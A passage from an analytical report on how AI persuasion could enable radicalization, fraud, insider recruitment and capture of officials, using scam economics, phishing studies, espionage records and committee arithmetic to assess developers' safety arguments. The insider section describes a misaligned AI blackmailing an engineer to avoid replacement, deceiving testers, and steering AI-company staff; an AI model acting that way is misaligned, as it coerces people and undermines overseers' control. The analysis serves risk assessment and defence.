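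A study of people at higher risk would need fewer participants. If the yearly rate of violence among people in crisis were one in 10,000 and chatbots doubled it, about 235,000 people in each group would be enough to detect the increase. A simple comparison could still mislead, because lonely people may use chatbots more and may also be more likely to become violent. A developer could avoid this problem by giving a randomly chosen half of its users a new safeguard first and comparing the number of emergencies in the two halves.

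Case reviews can work with far fewer people, if reviewers examine every attack in a country, not only those where a chatbot made the news. They also need a comparison group of similar people who did not attack anyone. Suppose 60 of 100 attackers had used chatbots heavily, compared with 160 of 400 people with similar views and backgrounds. The odds of heavy use would be 60 to 40 among the attackers and 160 to 240 in the comparison group, so they would be 2.25 times as high among the attackers. This would suggest that chatbots contribute to violence, though some attackers might have become heavy users because they were already planning an attack. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a study that compared 58 terrorists with 28 non-violent radicals in this way, and say that such studies are rare.

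Usage logs could help establish which came first. They record whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned violence, and whether the user's plans became more definite after encouraging replies. The court in Chail's case could date his conversations almost to the day. Outsiders often can't get these logs. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

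Researchers would need to compare attackers' chatbot logs with those of users who expressed the same thoughts but never acted. If the chatbot encouraged both groups equally, its encouragement alone could not explain why only the attackers turned to violence.

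## Fraud: from bulk scams to one payment clerk

Fraud is much easier to measure than terrorism because it is so common. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than a million complaints in 2025, and fraud accounted for about 85% of the reported losses (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026).

Bulk scams are an any-few threat, and payment fraud against a chosen company is a named-target threat. But both crimes can be profitable even if almost every attempt fails.

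### When an attempt pays

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, L the amount the victim loses to the scammer, and c the cost of the attempt. On average the attempt makes money if

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

If a conversation costs a scammer $1 and a victim loses $2,000 on average, the scammer breaks even with one success in 2,000 conversations. That is a success rate of 0.05%, half the rate that Dassanayake and colleagues gave as an example of an acceptable limit, so a model could pass their test and still earn a scammer money.

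The condition also holds for the payment clerk. Because L may be millions of dollars, p can be very small even if c is thousands, but the thief has to be able to afford a probable failure.

### Why a scammer might want most people to laugh

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used a version of this condition to explain why scammers mention Nigeria even though many people associate such stories with fraud. In an online catalogue of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country, although the scammers could easily have named a country elsewhere.

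Herley argues that sending the email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply takes a lot of work. The scammer loses money on people who reply, use up hours of his time and then back out. An absurd story discourages them from replying. A more plausible email would probably find more victims, but also attract so many people who later back out that the scammer would earn less.

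In Herley's model, the scammer looks for signs of who is likely to pay and pursues only the best prospects. Suppose one person in ten would pay, and the net gain from each payer is nine times the cost of pursuing someone. If the scammer pursues everybody, he only breaks even, because the gain from each payer is offset by the losses on nine non-payers. If he can tell a payer from a non-payer nine times in ten, he does best by pursuing about 82% of the payers and 18% of the rest. Out of every 100 people, he then gains about 74 times the cost of one attempt from the payers and loses about 16 times that cost on the others.

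The average person's resistance is therefore a poor guide to whether a scam will work. Herley suggests that perhaps one person in 10,000, or fewer, would fall for the Nigerian scam. At one in 10,000, an experiment on 1,000 randomly chosen people would have about a 90% chance of including no victims, and the researchers might conclude that the scam was harmless.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counted the emails sent, not the ones that worked. The Nigerian emails might come from beginners who rarely succeed. Interviews provide better evidence that scammers filter their targets. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, which befriend or court people over weeks before steering them into fake investments. Most were trafficking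 survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. The insiders described looking for people who had money and seemed lonely or trusting, and dropping those who kept expressing doubts.

AI could make this filtering less necessary. Suppose one person in 1,000 would pay, and the net gain from each payer is 20 times the cost of pursuing someone. In Herley's model, a scammer who can tell payers from non-payers nine times in ten would pursue only about 11% of the payers. If AI made each pursuit ten times cheaper, the scammer would pursue about half of them. The number of victims would rise almost fivefold, even if no one became easier to persuade.

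### Which outcome to measure

Most persuasion experiments test whether people change their opinion on a question they know is disputed. Fraud usually requires the victim to believe something false about a plain fact, such as who sent a message or whether an investment fund exists, and then take one action. A clerk whose job is to pay invoices can be defrauded without any change in attitude if the clerk believes that a request came from the finance director. A model could therefore be poor at changing opinions and still help someone commit fraud.

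Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with fictitious investments come closer to fraud, but little money was at stake. Studies of fraudulent messages can also measure the wrong thing. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 working adults simulated scam emails that GPT-4o had written about their own workplaces. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and said what they would do with it. Each of three additions of personal detail raised the rating by 2.4 points and the odds of intending to click by 28%. Together, the additions raised the rating by only about 7 points but doubled the odds of intending to click. Participants knew the emails were fake and only reported what they would do, and Francia and colleagues caution that the result does not estimate behaviour in a real inbox.

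An average is useful if it is a conversion rate, the share of people who do what the scammer wants. A bulk scam's expected takings are the number of people approached multiplied by the conversion rate and the average loss per victim. This holds whether everyone is slightly vulnerable or a few people are extremely vulnerable.

But the success rate has to come from the people scammers reach. The volunteers in Francia and colleagues' study had an average age of 37, whereas people aged 60 and over reported 37% of the losses in the FBI's figures. The cost and the success rate also have to refer to the same people. If a scammer pays $1 for each conversation, the relevant rate is the share of conversations that succeed, which may be far higher than the share of emails that do.

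### Phishing emails

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a harmful link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing tailors the message to the recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2024, divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% for arbitrary phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails with some human help. With roughly 25 people in each group, these rates could easily be off by 20 points, so the study shows that AI emails can get many clicks but not that they work as well as experts' emails.

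In a much larger field experiment, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to the 7,741 employees of a university as part of its security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*). Personalized emails had a click rate of 10.0% when AI wrote them and 24.2% when an experienced researcher did. Generic emails had lower click rates, 3.7% when AI wrote them and 4.1% when people did.

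Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Most recipients of the generic emails were employees with no public information online, who may use email differently from the others. About 600 people with public information also received generic emails, and their click rates averaged roughly 6% across the subgroups. Compared with that rate, personalization less than doubled clicks. Having more information about a recipient also did not raise the AI's click rate, which was 6.3% among the employees with the most public information and over 12% among the rest.

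The experiment also lets us consider cost separately from persuasion. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, while the AI emails cost about $0.03 each. The table prices the researcher's time at two assumed wages.

| Who writes the personalized emails | Click rate | Cost per email | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10.0% | $0.03 | $0.30 |
| A person paid $20 an hour | 24.2% | $2.33 | $9.64 |
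| A person paid $1 an hour | 24.2% | $0.12 | $0.48 |

The AI persuaded people less than half as often as the researcher did. If human labor costs $20 an hour, the AI still produced about 32 times as many clicks per dollar, because its emails were 78 times cheaper. At $1 an hour, most of that advantage disappears, but few people working for that wage would write as well as a security researcher.

A determined attacker might get higher click rates than these. The university had told its staff to expect phishing a week before the first emails went out, and the AI emails came from freely available models running on a single graphics card. On the other hand, the university let the emails past its spam filter, and many people who click a link would stop before entering a password or sending money.

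### Conversations that build trust

A scammer has more chances to overcome a target's doubts in a conversation than in a single email, but the target also has more chances to notice something wrong. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), 240 people played a secretary at an invented company and took calls from an AI voice system. Overall, 52% disclosed information they were supposed to protect, including 77% of those given no warning and 33% of those given the strongest warning. Longer calls were slightly less successful. The participants were protecting made-up secrets, so real employees would probably be more careful. But the drop from 77% to 33% shows that success depends heavily on the target's training as well as the model.

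Gressel and colleagues tested something closer to a romance scam. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. At the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten people installed it when the AI asked, and four when the human asked. Participants also reported trusting the AI more.

This is the best evidence here that AI can be more persuasive than a human scammer, but it is weak. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, whereas experienced scammers have months of practice. The AI and human partners also recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, which may have appealed to different people. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

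All 34 gang insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages, but none reported that AI was running a whole scam. Managers left the final stage, when the victim pays, to their most experienced people. Insiders also said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model.

In the operation that Gressel and colleagues studied most closely, 87% of staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust. If models become cheap enough to replace them, the remaining staff could handle many more victims without being any better at getting victims to pay.

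### What victims report losing

Most payment fraud against companies falls under business email compromise, in which a fraudster impersonates a business contact or takes over the contact's email account.

| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Number | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | $123,000 |
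| All types, AI mentioned | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |
| Investment fraud, AI mentioned | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise, AI mentioned | 135 | $30 million | $224,100 |

With losses this large, a scam can be profitable even if each attempt is fairly expensive. An investment scammer who spends $100 on each target and takes $118,500 from each victim needs only one success in about 1,200 attempts to break even.

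Complaints that mention AI account for about 4% of all losses and 1% of losses from business email compromise. The true shares are probably higher because, as the FBI points out, victims often cannot tell that a scammer used AI. But a scam that used AI might have succeeded without it, so a higher share would not show that AI caused the losses. We also can't tell from complaints how persuasive the scams were, because nobody counts the people who ignored the same messages.

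Total losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025. Hong Kong police recorded about 43,000 fraud cases that year, around 3% fewer than in 2024 and the first fall after years of increases, according to the Hong Kong government. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures losses and the second measures cases. Still, scammers in both places had access to much the same AI, so the fall in Hong Kong suggests that better models alone aren't enough to drive fraud up everywhere.

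### The Arup payment

In January 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, joined a video meeting with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. They were deepfakes, synthetic video or audio of real people. The employee had been suspicious at first but then sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers, as Fortune (2024) reported.

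According to the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, which does not name the company, the meeting was a recording made from public videos, and nobody in it interacted with the employee. The fraudsters gave their instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. Early accounts had given the impression that AI persuaded the employee through conversation. In fact, the deepfake made a false identity believable and the employee followed a senior manager's instructions out of habit, so a test of how well a chatbot argues would not have revealed this danger.

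The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the fraudsters had told other employees to attend too, and had contacted staff through several channels. If any of those employees could have authorized the transfers, the fraudsters needed to deceive only one of several people, which would have made the attempt partly an any-few threat. In May 2024, an employee of another multinational company lost nearly HK$4 million (about $500,000) after a similar video meeting.

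### What a developer would have to show

So far, AI seems to have contributed to fraud more by lowering costs and improving impersonation than by improving persuasion. In the university phishing experiment, AI was less persuasive than a skilled person but far cheaper. In the Arup case, the fraudsters' advantage came from a fake identity. Only the week-long messaging experiment suggests a large advantage in persuasion, and it had just 22 participants. This judgement is most likely to change for longer conversations, because researchers have tested them least.

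A developer therefore can't make an inability argument by showing that its model is no more persuasive than a human scammer. Human scammers already succeed, and an equally persuasive but cheaper model would let them approach more people. For bulk fraud, the developer has to show that p is below c/L, a limit that falls as the model gets cheaper to run.

Such a test needs a manageable number of people. By the rule of three, 6,000 conversations without a success would put the success rate p below 0.05% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a radicalization rate of one in ten million would take 30 million people. Researchers can't ethically take people's savings, but they can use an easier step as a proxy, such as clicking a link during an employer's security training.

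Existing models already get too many clicks for click rates to support an inability argument. Czybik and colleagues sent personalized AI emails to university staff, and 10% of them clicked. Suppose a scammer pays $0.03 for each email and another $1 to follow up each click, and takes $2,000 from each victim. The scam makes money if about one in 1,500 of the people who click goes on to pay. A developer would need strong evidence to claim that the true share is lower.

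The developer could argue instead that its model adds little, because scammers can use free models or cheap labour. This may well be true, but the developer would still be conceding that the model can cause harm, and disputing how much extra harm it causes.

A bulk scam's conversion rate also doesn't apply to a particular payment clerk. The clerk may have had training, and the company may require a phone call to confirm large payments or a second person to approve them. If each of two approvers has an independent 10% chance of being fooled, the chance of fooling both is 1%, but if both attend the same fake meeting, it could be close to 10%. A developer can't count on these precautions, because an inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, and some companies let one person send the money.

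## Recruiting an insider: one success in a small group

An outsider, or an AI system acting for itself, needs one person with access who will leak a file, approve something they should refuse, or ignore wrongdoing. A second approver can stop a payment that a deceived clerk has approved, but anyone who can read a secret can leak it.

Like radicalization, recruiting an insider is an any-few threat, and it matters little who yields. But the pool is tens or hundreds of people instead of a billion, so a success rate of one in ten million would be useless, and the persuader needs one closer to one in a few hundred.

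### What one report does to the odds

Suppose 200 employees have access, and each has a 0.5% chance of being persuaded by a single attempt. If each is approached once, the chance that at least one is persuaded is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. With a success probability of 0.1% per attempt, which Dassanayake and colleagues suggest as an acceptable limit, the chance is about 18%.

These figures assume that the persuader can approach all 200 people whatever happens. In practice, somebody may tell the security team. Suppose the persuader approaches people one at a time, and each approach ends in success with probability p, in a report with probability r, or in neither. If one report ends the campaign, the chance of success on exactly the kth approach is p(1 − p − r)^(k − 1), because all the earlier approaches must have ended in neither. Adding these up over N people gives

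P(success) = p / (p + r) × [1 − (1 − p − r)^N]

With p at 0.5% and r at 20%, the chance of success falls from 63% to about 2.4%.

| Chance that an approach leads to a report (r) | 200 people, p = 0.5% | 200 people, p = 0.1% | 20 people, p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 18% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 32% | 8% | 8.7% |
| 5% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 39% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

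The benefit of restricting access depends on whether people report approaches. If nobody does, cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 20 reduces the risk by more than four fifths. At a reporting rate of 20%, the same cut makes almost no difference, because the campaign lasts only about five approaches on average. The chance of success is then roughly p/r, where p is the chance that a single approach succeeds and r is the reporting rate, so halving p or doubling r roughly halves it.

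The assumption that one report ends the whole recruitment effort matters just as much. If the security team acts on only one report in ten, the effective reporting rate is 2%, and the chance of success rises from 2.4% to about 20%.

A reporting rate of 20% is plausible for approaches by strangers. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes a 2020 experiment in which psychologists at the American research organisation posed as a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary and contacted 300 randomly chosen employees of one company on LinkedIn. Each employee got three messages, modelled on real ones, and each message went further than the last. No more than 39% of the employees reported them. If all three messages were equally likely to prompt a report, the rate was at most 15% per message.

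The reporting rate could be much lower for an AI system that employees already use at work. Someone who gets bad advice from a familiar tool will probably suspect a mistake before they suspect a hostile approach, and may see nothing to report.

### How spies have been recruited

Espionage has the fullest public record of successful recruitment. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Of the 207 whose route into spying is known, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of those 87, friends 22 and family members eight.

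Recruitment seems even rarer outside espionage. *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, covers about 1,100 insiders in American cases of fraud, sabotage, misuse and theft of intellectual property. Outsiders had recruited or induced 14% of them.

Recruited insiders may be a minority in these figures because few employees ever receive a serious approach, and a cheap model could approach many more. A developer could cite the figures to argue that persuasion by outsiders causes only a minority of betrayals, but they do not show that recruiters usually fail.

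Accounts of why people spy often use the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces it to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Herbig's categories are slightly different and include divided loyalties, which means putting another country or cause first, and ingratiation, a wish to please somebody. The table shows Herbig's counts as shares of the people who began spying in each period. Many had several motives, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

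| Motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Disgruntlement | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Ingratiation | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Recognition or ego | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Thrills | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Coercion | 10% | 3% | 3% |

Money is still the most common motive, although 68% of spies who began after 1990 were not paid. The motives that have grown most are those that conversation can encourage without payment, such as the wish to serve a cause, please a friend or feel important. An experiment on opinions about tax policy doesn't measure any of these. The categories of motive are rough because Herbig worked from published sources, which sometimes gave only the spy's own later justification.

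### How long recruitment takes

Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who gathered information for a Chinese official, recruited two of the sources Herbig describes. One was James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer whom Kuo knew from their country club. In 1997, Fondren began writing opinion papers for Kuo's contact at $800 to $1,500 each. About four years later, in 2001, he returned to government work and regained his Top Secret clearance. Some of his later papers included classified information.

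The other source, a Pentagon weapons analyst named Gregg Bergersen, took less than two years. Kuo met him at a party in 2006, offered him the prospect of a consulting job, and paid for meals, trips and gambling in Las Vegas. Kuo asked for unclassified reports first and classified ones later. The FBI arrested both men in February 2008.

Bergersen believed that the information was going to Taiwan, so nobody had to persuade him to spy for China, which would have been a much larger shift. His case suggests that recruiting an insider doesn't always require a very large change in the person. A false story can make the act seem less serious, and a series of small requests can make each step seem minor. An experiment with a single conversation would test only the first step, and people who agree to it might still refuse the last.

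Cultivating an insider takes a human recruiter a long time, which limits how many people the recruiter can befriend. A model could maintain hundreds of these relationships at once. The best evidence that it could also build the necessary trust is a small, week-long messaging experiment by Gressel and colleagues.

### Debt, divorce and other crises

Susceptibility also changes over time. Herbig describes a common pattern in which a personal problem builds over months until some event, such as one more lawyer's bill during a divorce, makes espionage look like the only solution left. Of the 209 offenders, 33% reportedly had trouble with debt in the six months before they began. Ten percent had marital problems, and 9% had separated or divorced.

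These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because many loyal employees also have debts. The true shares could also be higher, since Herbig's sources often don't mention the offender's private life. Still, if crises matter, a person's p can change over time. A developer that tested 200 employees this year and saw none give way would know little about how one of them would respond if their marriage ended next year.

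Colleagues might notice such a crisis, or its aftermath. While spying, 21% of the offenders showed unexplained wealth. But Herbig reports that colleagues rarely tell the authorities about worrying behaviour. In a 1994 poll, Americans split evenly between those who thought people should immediately report a co-worker for breaking security rules and those who would first advise the co-worker to stop.

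### Approaches through job sites

Foreign intelligence services already contact large numbers of potential insiders online. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British nationals on LinkedIn over five years (BBC's *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets*). MI5 later put the number of people contacted through networking sites at over 20,000, according to TechRadar's *MI5 claims Chinese spies are using LinkedIn to steal Western secrets*.

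In June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued their first joint bulletin on the subject. It concerns China's military intelligence services, which had placed thousands of job adverts (The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*). China has repeatedly rejected such accusations (Daily Maverick's *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat*, 2026).

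The bulletin, which appears on a Canadian government website as *Safeguarding our secrets*, describes officers posing as recruiters for consultancies outside China. They rank applicants by likely access to sensitive information and ask for a trial report on a subject such as trade or defence. Then they say the client wants more privileged material. Recruits receive a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report. The targets include academics, journalists and think-tank staff as well as people with security clearances.

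An advert lets the most willing people identify themselves, much as an implausible scam email does. The success rate could therefore be far higher among applicants than among everyone with access.

None of these sources gives a success rate. Approaches to 20,000 people would produce about 20 recruits if p were 0.1%, and about two if it were 0.01%. According to the bulletin, agencies have identified people who took part, and some lost their jobs or clearances or faced prosecution, but it gives no count. To estimate p, a developer would need to know both how many approaches were made and how many worked, including the ones nobody discovered.

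### AI systems and the people who work with them

The persuader could also be the company's own AI system. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might promise rewards to ambitious employees or threaten to reveal something embarrassing. It might also convince employees that it has moral status and that the company is mistreating it. An employee who believed this could act against the company in good faith, which corresponds to Herbig's divided loyalties.

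Dassanayake and colleagues cite Anthropic simulations in which Claude 4 Opus, facing replacement, tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in 84% of scenarios. These simulations don't show whether a real engineer would comply. Blackmail may also be a poor way to recruit someone, since coercion played a part in only two of the 67 espionage cases that began after 1990.

An experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, which Dassanayake and colleagues also cite, is evidence that models can influence people who have a reason to resist. Participants were paid to answer quiz questions correctly, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than human persuaders at steering them to both right and wrong answers. However, they had far less to lose than an insider risking a career, and they had no duty to protect anything.

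*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, confirms that AI agents tried to deceive real people during testing, without success.

The only estimates for particular employees are guesses by experts. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) surveyed eight researchers about five scenarios in which an AI system influences someone at an AI company, with targets ranging from engineers to senior decision-makers. On average, the researchers thought a scheming system would raise the chance of a harmful decision by about 20 to 30 percentage points compared with one that was not scheming.

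The experts' answers varied widely, from under 5 points to over 30 for one scenario. Low estimates tended to come from people who expected safeguards to stop the attempt, and high estimates from people who assumed the attempt had already reached the employee. The table above shows the same division, since its top row ignores safeguards and its lower rows depend on them. The experts may therefore disagree less about how persuasive AI is than their answers suggest, although some also differed over whether an emotional bond with a chatbot would have much effect.

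If p really were 20%, reporting would offer much less protection, because the persuader would succeed half the time even with r at 20%. But several of the scenarios involve a decision the employee believes is right, which is a much smaller step than knowingly leaking a secret. A developer should therefore estimate p separately for honest mistakes and deliberate betrayal. Levy and colleagues have designed experiments that could measure the effect on people's decisions but have not yet run them with human participants.

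### Whether loyalty protects a company

A developer might object that employees with access to secrets are much harder to persuade than people who join online studies. Employers vet and train them, and they risk prison if they betray secrets. Taylor and Snow (1997) state in *Cold War Spies* that fewer than 0.001% of Americans with access to classified information ever commit treason. If each approach had that probability of success, a persuader who approached 200 people would have at most a 0.2% chance of recruiting anyone.

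But the treason rate doesn't measure how often approaches succeed, because most people with access are never approached. Suppose only one in 100 is, and every traitor is in that group. A treason rate of 0.001% would then mean that 0.1% of approaches succeed, which brings the chance of at least one success among 200 people approached back to 18%. The real share is unknown. The treason rate also leaves out anyone investigators never caught.

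The usual reply to the objection is that only the least resistant person matters. If 199 of the 200 employees could never be recruited and the last one certainly could, training that makes the 199 even more resistant doesn't reduce the chance of a successful recruitment.

The other 199 people matter again if they might report the persuader. If each has a 20% chance of reporting an approach, a persuader who approaches people in random order has only a 2.5% chance of reaching the susceptible person before a report ends the campaign. Narrowing the search to ten people, including the susceptible one, would raise that chance to about 45%.

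Known warning signs are much less precise than that. Suppose 10% of the staff have serious debts, and the susceptible person has a 33% chance of being one of them, which is the share of spies Herbig found had serious debts. Starting with the 20 people in debt would raise the chance of success from 2.5% to about 8%. A model that learned about each employee through months of conversation might do better, but nobody has measured by how much.

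So loyal staff do protect a company, as the objection says, but mainly by reporting approaches. This makes an inability argument harder, because it has to hold with every safeguard off, including reporting. To keep the chance of recruiting anyone among 200 people below 1% without relying on reports, a developer would have to show that p is below about one in 20,000. With a reporting rate of 20%, one in 500 would be enough.

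A developer that relies on the easier figure is making a control argument, and needs evidence that its staff would report a recruitment attempt and that someone would act on the report in time. It could repeat MITRE's experiment on its own employees, with messages from its AI system as well as from a stranger on LinkedIn.

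## Capturing an official: one named person or a small committee

Reporting by employees protects a company because a recruiter usually has to approach several of them before one agrees. Someone who wants a decision from a particular minister needs to approach only that minister. The approach may not look suspicious, because people routinely argue with ministers.

Capture means steady influence over a person, such as a minister, regulator, judge, military commander or chief executive, whose decisions bind others. The threat targets that particular person because nobody else can make the decision. It doesn't have to involve a crime, and a captured regulator may believe every decision was right.

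### One person, many decisions

With one target and one attempt, the chance of success is the chance of persuading that particular person, which an average across many people doesn't determine. A model that sways exactly 2% of volunteers could have anywhere from a 0 to 100% chance of swaying a given official.

The required shift can be very small when a decision is already close. Suppose a regulator scores applications from 0 to 100 and approves those that reach 50. An adviser who adds two points to every score makes no difference to an application at 30, but gets one at 49 approved. If scores are spread evenly, about two applications in every 100 change from rejection to approval. Someone who needs one particular application approved therefore has about a 2% chance that the extra points will change the result if they don't know its score, but is almost certain to succeed if they know it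 stands at 49.

So a small average effect is less reassuring here than it looks. Broad, the hypothetical model that moves everyone by one point, would be useless for recruiting a spy, but it could change the outcome of a case this close.

### Committees, vetoes and shared advisers

Suppose a committee of five decides by majority, all five members oppose a proposal, and a persuader has a 0.2 chance of swaying each of them independently. The chance of swaying at least three is

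10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

If all five rely on the same adviser, and it sways either all of them or none, the chance is 20%. The effect of a shared adviser depends on how many members the persuader still needs.

| What the persuader needs | Members swayed independently | All follow one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All five, because each can veto the proposal | 0.03% | 20% |
| Three of the five | 5.8% | 20% |
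| Two of four, because one member already agrees | 18% | 20% |
| One of three, because two members already agree | 49% | 20% |
| Any one of five, to veto something the others want | 67% | 20% |

Vetoes protect well against a persuader who wants something done, as long as the committee members who hold them decide independently. Suppose a persuader has a 20% chance of swaying each of five members. If they decide independently, the chance of swaying all five is about 0.03%. If they all follow one adviser, whom the persuader also has a 20% chance of swaying, the chance is 20%, which is 625 times as high. If they follow the adviser on only one issue in ten and decide independently on the rest, the chance is still about 2%, more than 60 times the independent figure.

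Vetoes also help a persuader who wants to stop something. A company trying to block a new safety rule would need to persuade only one of the five members, and would have a better chance if the members all had different advisers.

The same arithmetic applies to honest mistakes. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which explains why groups can judge better than individuals. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right 94% of the time. If all five repeat one adviser's answer, the majority is right only as often as the adviser. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that people have always shared newspapers and evidence, but point out that a rival can publicly challenge a newspaper's mistake. A rival can't challenge what an assistant tells a committee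 member in private, because nobody else sees it.

An official can consult several models as a precaution. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, describes doing this in her own academic work when an answer isn't immediately obvious, preferably with models from different countries. Consulting several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and models with similar training may make the same ones.

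### Four routes to an official

Persuasion experiments usually test argument in a single conversation, which may be the least important way to capture an official. Linch points out that the strongest laboratory results come from single sessions on narrow tasks, and defines persuasion more broadly to include building relationships and directing people's attention.

An official could also be captured through long reliance on an AI adviser. After a year of good advice, an official has reason to check the next answer less carefully. The closest test of this is the eight-week covert campaign by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, but it covered only one economic policy, whereas an official may ask an adviser about hundreds of matters, including many on which they have no view yet.

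Someone can also steer an official's decision without arguing for anything, by controlling which information reaches the official. Vivalt and Coville (2023) note in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings. Someone who influences the person writing the briefing may never need to contact the policymaker. Standard experiments don't test this route, because the volunteers hear the persuader's case directly.

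In a near miss in 2026, a chatbot's error reached American military commanders this way. The military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and prepared to intercept it. Officials' checks revealed in time that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo, according to a letter to President Trump from House Judiciary Democrats (2026), which cites CNN. Nobody was trying to persuade anyone, and the commanders did not have to use the chatbot themselves to be affected by its error.

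The remaining route is flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people made decisions on topics such as investments and public policy with advice from a model. The model was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks, yet its advice pulled people's decisions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, rather than pushing them further in the direction they already leaned. This is reassuring about one official with a bad idea, but less so about a committee, whose members may converge if they consult the same model. The tasks also can't show whether flattery makes people come back more often, which would make it easier to capture an official through long reliance.

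### How officials respond to evidence

Experiments on real policymakers are rare, and the best of them used people rather than AI to deliver the message. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) studied Brazilian mayors, who are directly elected and have considerable personal power over local policy. At a convention, the researchers invited randomly selected mayors to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came.

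Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were using such letters. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by 10 percentage points. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have adopted the letters at the control group's rate, and the session dissuaded nobody, it persuaded about 15% of the attending mayors who would not otherwise have used them. That is roughly 150 times Dassanayake and colleagues' illustrative limit of 0.1%.

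But the mayors had good reasons to be persuaded. The evidence was true, the policy was cheap, and the session came from a municipal association they trusted. Hjort and colleagues warn that mayors might respond differently to other sources. The result shows that one short presentation can change what a government does more than a year later. It doesn't show that one can get an official to adopt a harmful policy.

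In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues measured how 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, changed their beliefs after seeing research on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials' beliefs moved towards the findings, but about a quarter of them did not change their beliefs at all. A persuader who needs one particular mayor can't tell from the average whether that mayor is in that quarter.

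Vivalt and Coville looked for biases that a persuader could exploit. They surveyed government officials, aid-agency staff and researchers, many of them at development workshops, and showed them estimates of how well programmes worked. People gave more weight to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to how uncertain the estimates were. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a perfect reasoner with the same starting beliefs would, and to make their range for the true effect 31% too narrow.

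The officials' biases did not differ significantly from the researchers', so experience in government did not seem to reduce them. But Hjort and colleagues found little sign that their participants favoured good news, so that bias may depend on the setting.

If officials overreact to encouraging but uncertain results, a persuader could mislead them without lying, by choosing small studies with favourable findings. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), a commentary on the Brazilian research, warns that many interested parties already try to sway local policymakers with selective evidence. Whoever writes a briefing also chooses how to present a study's precision, and Vivalt and Coville found that people took more account of precision when they saw the number of participants instead of a confidence interval.

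### What a biased adviser does to a budget

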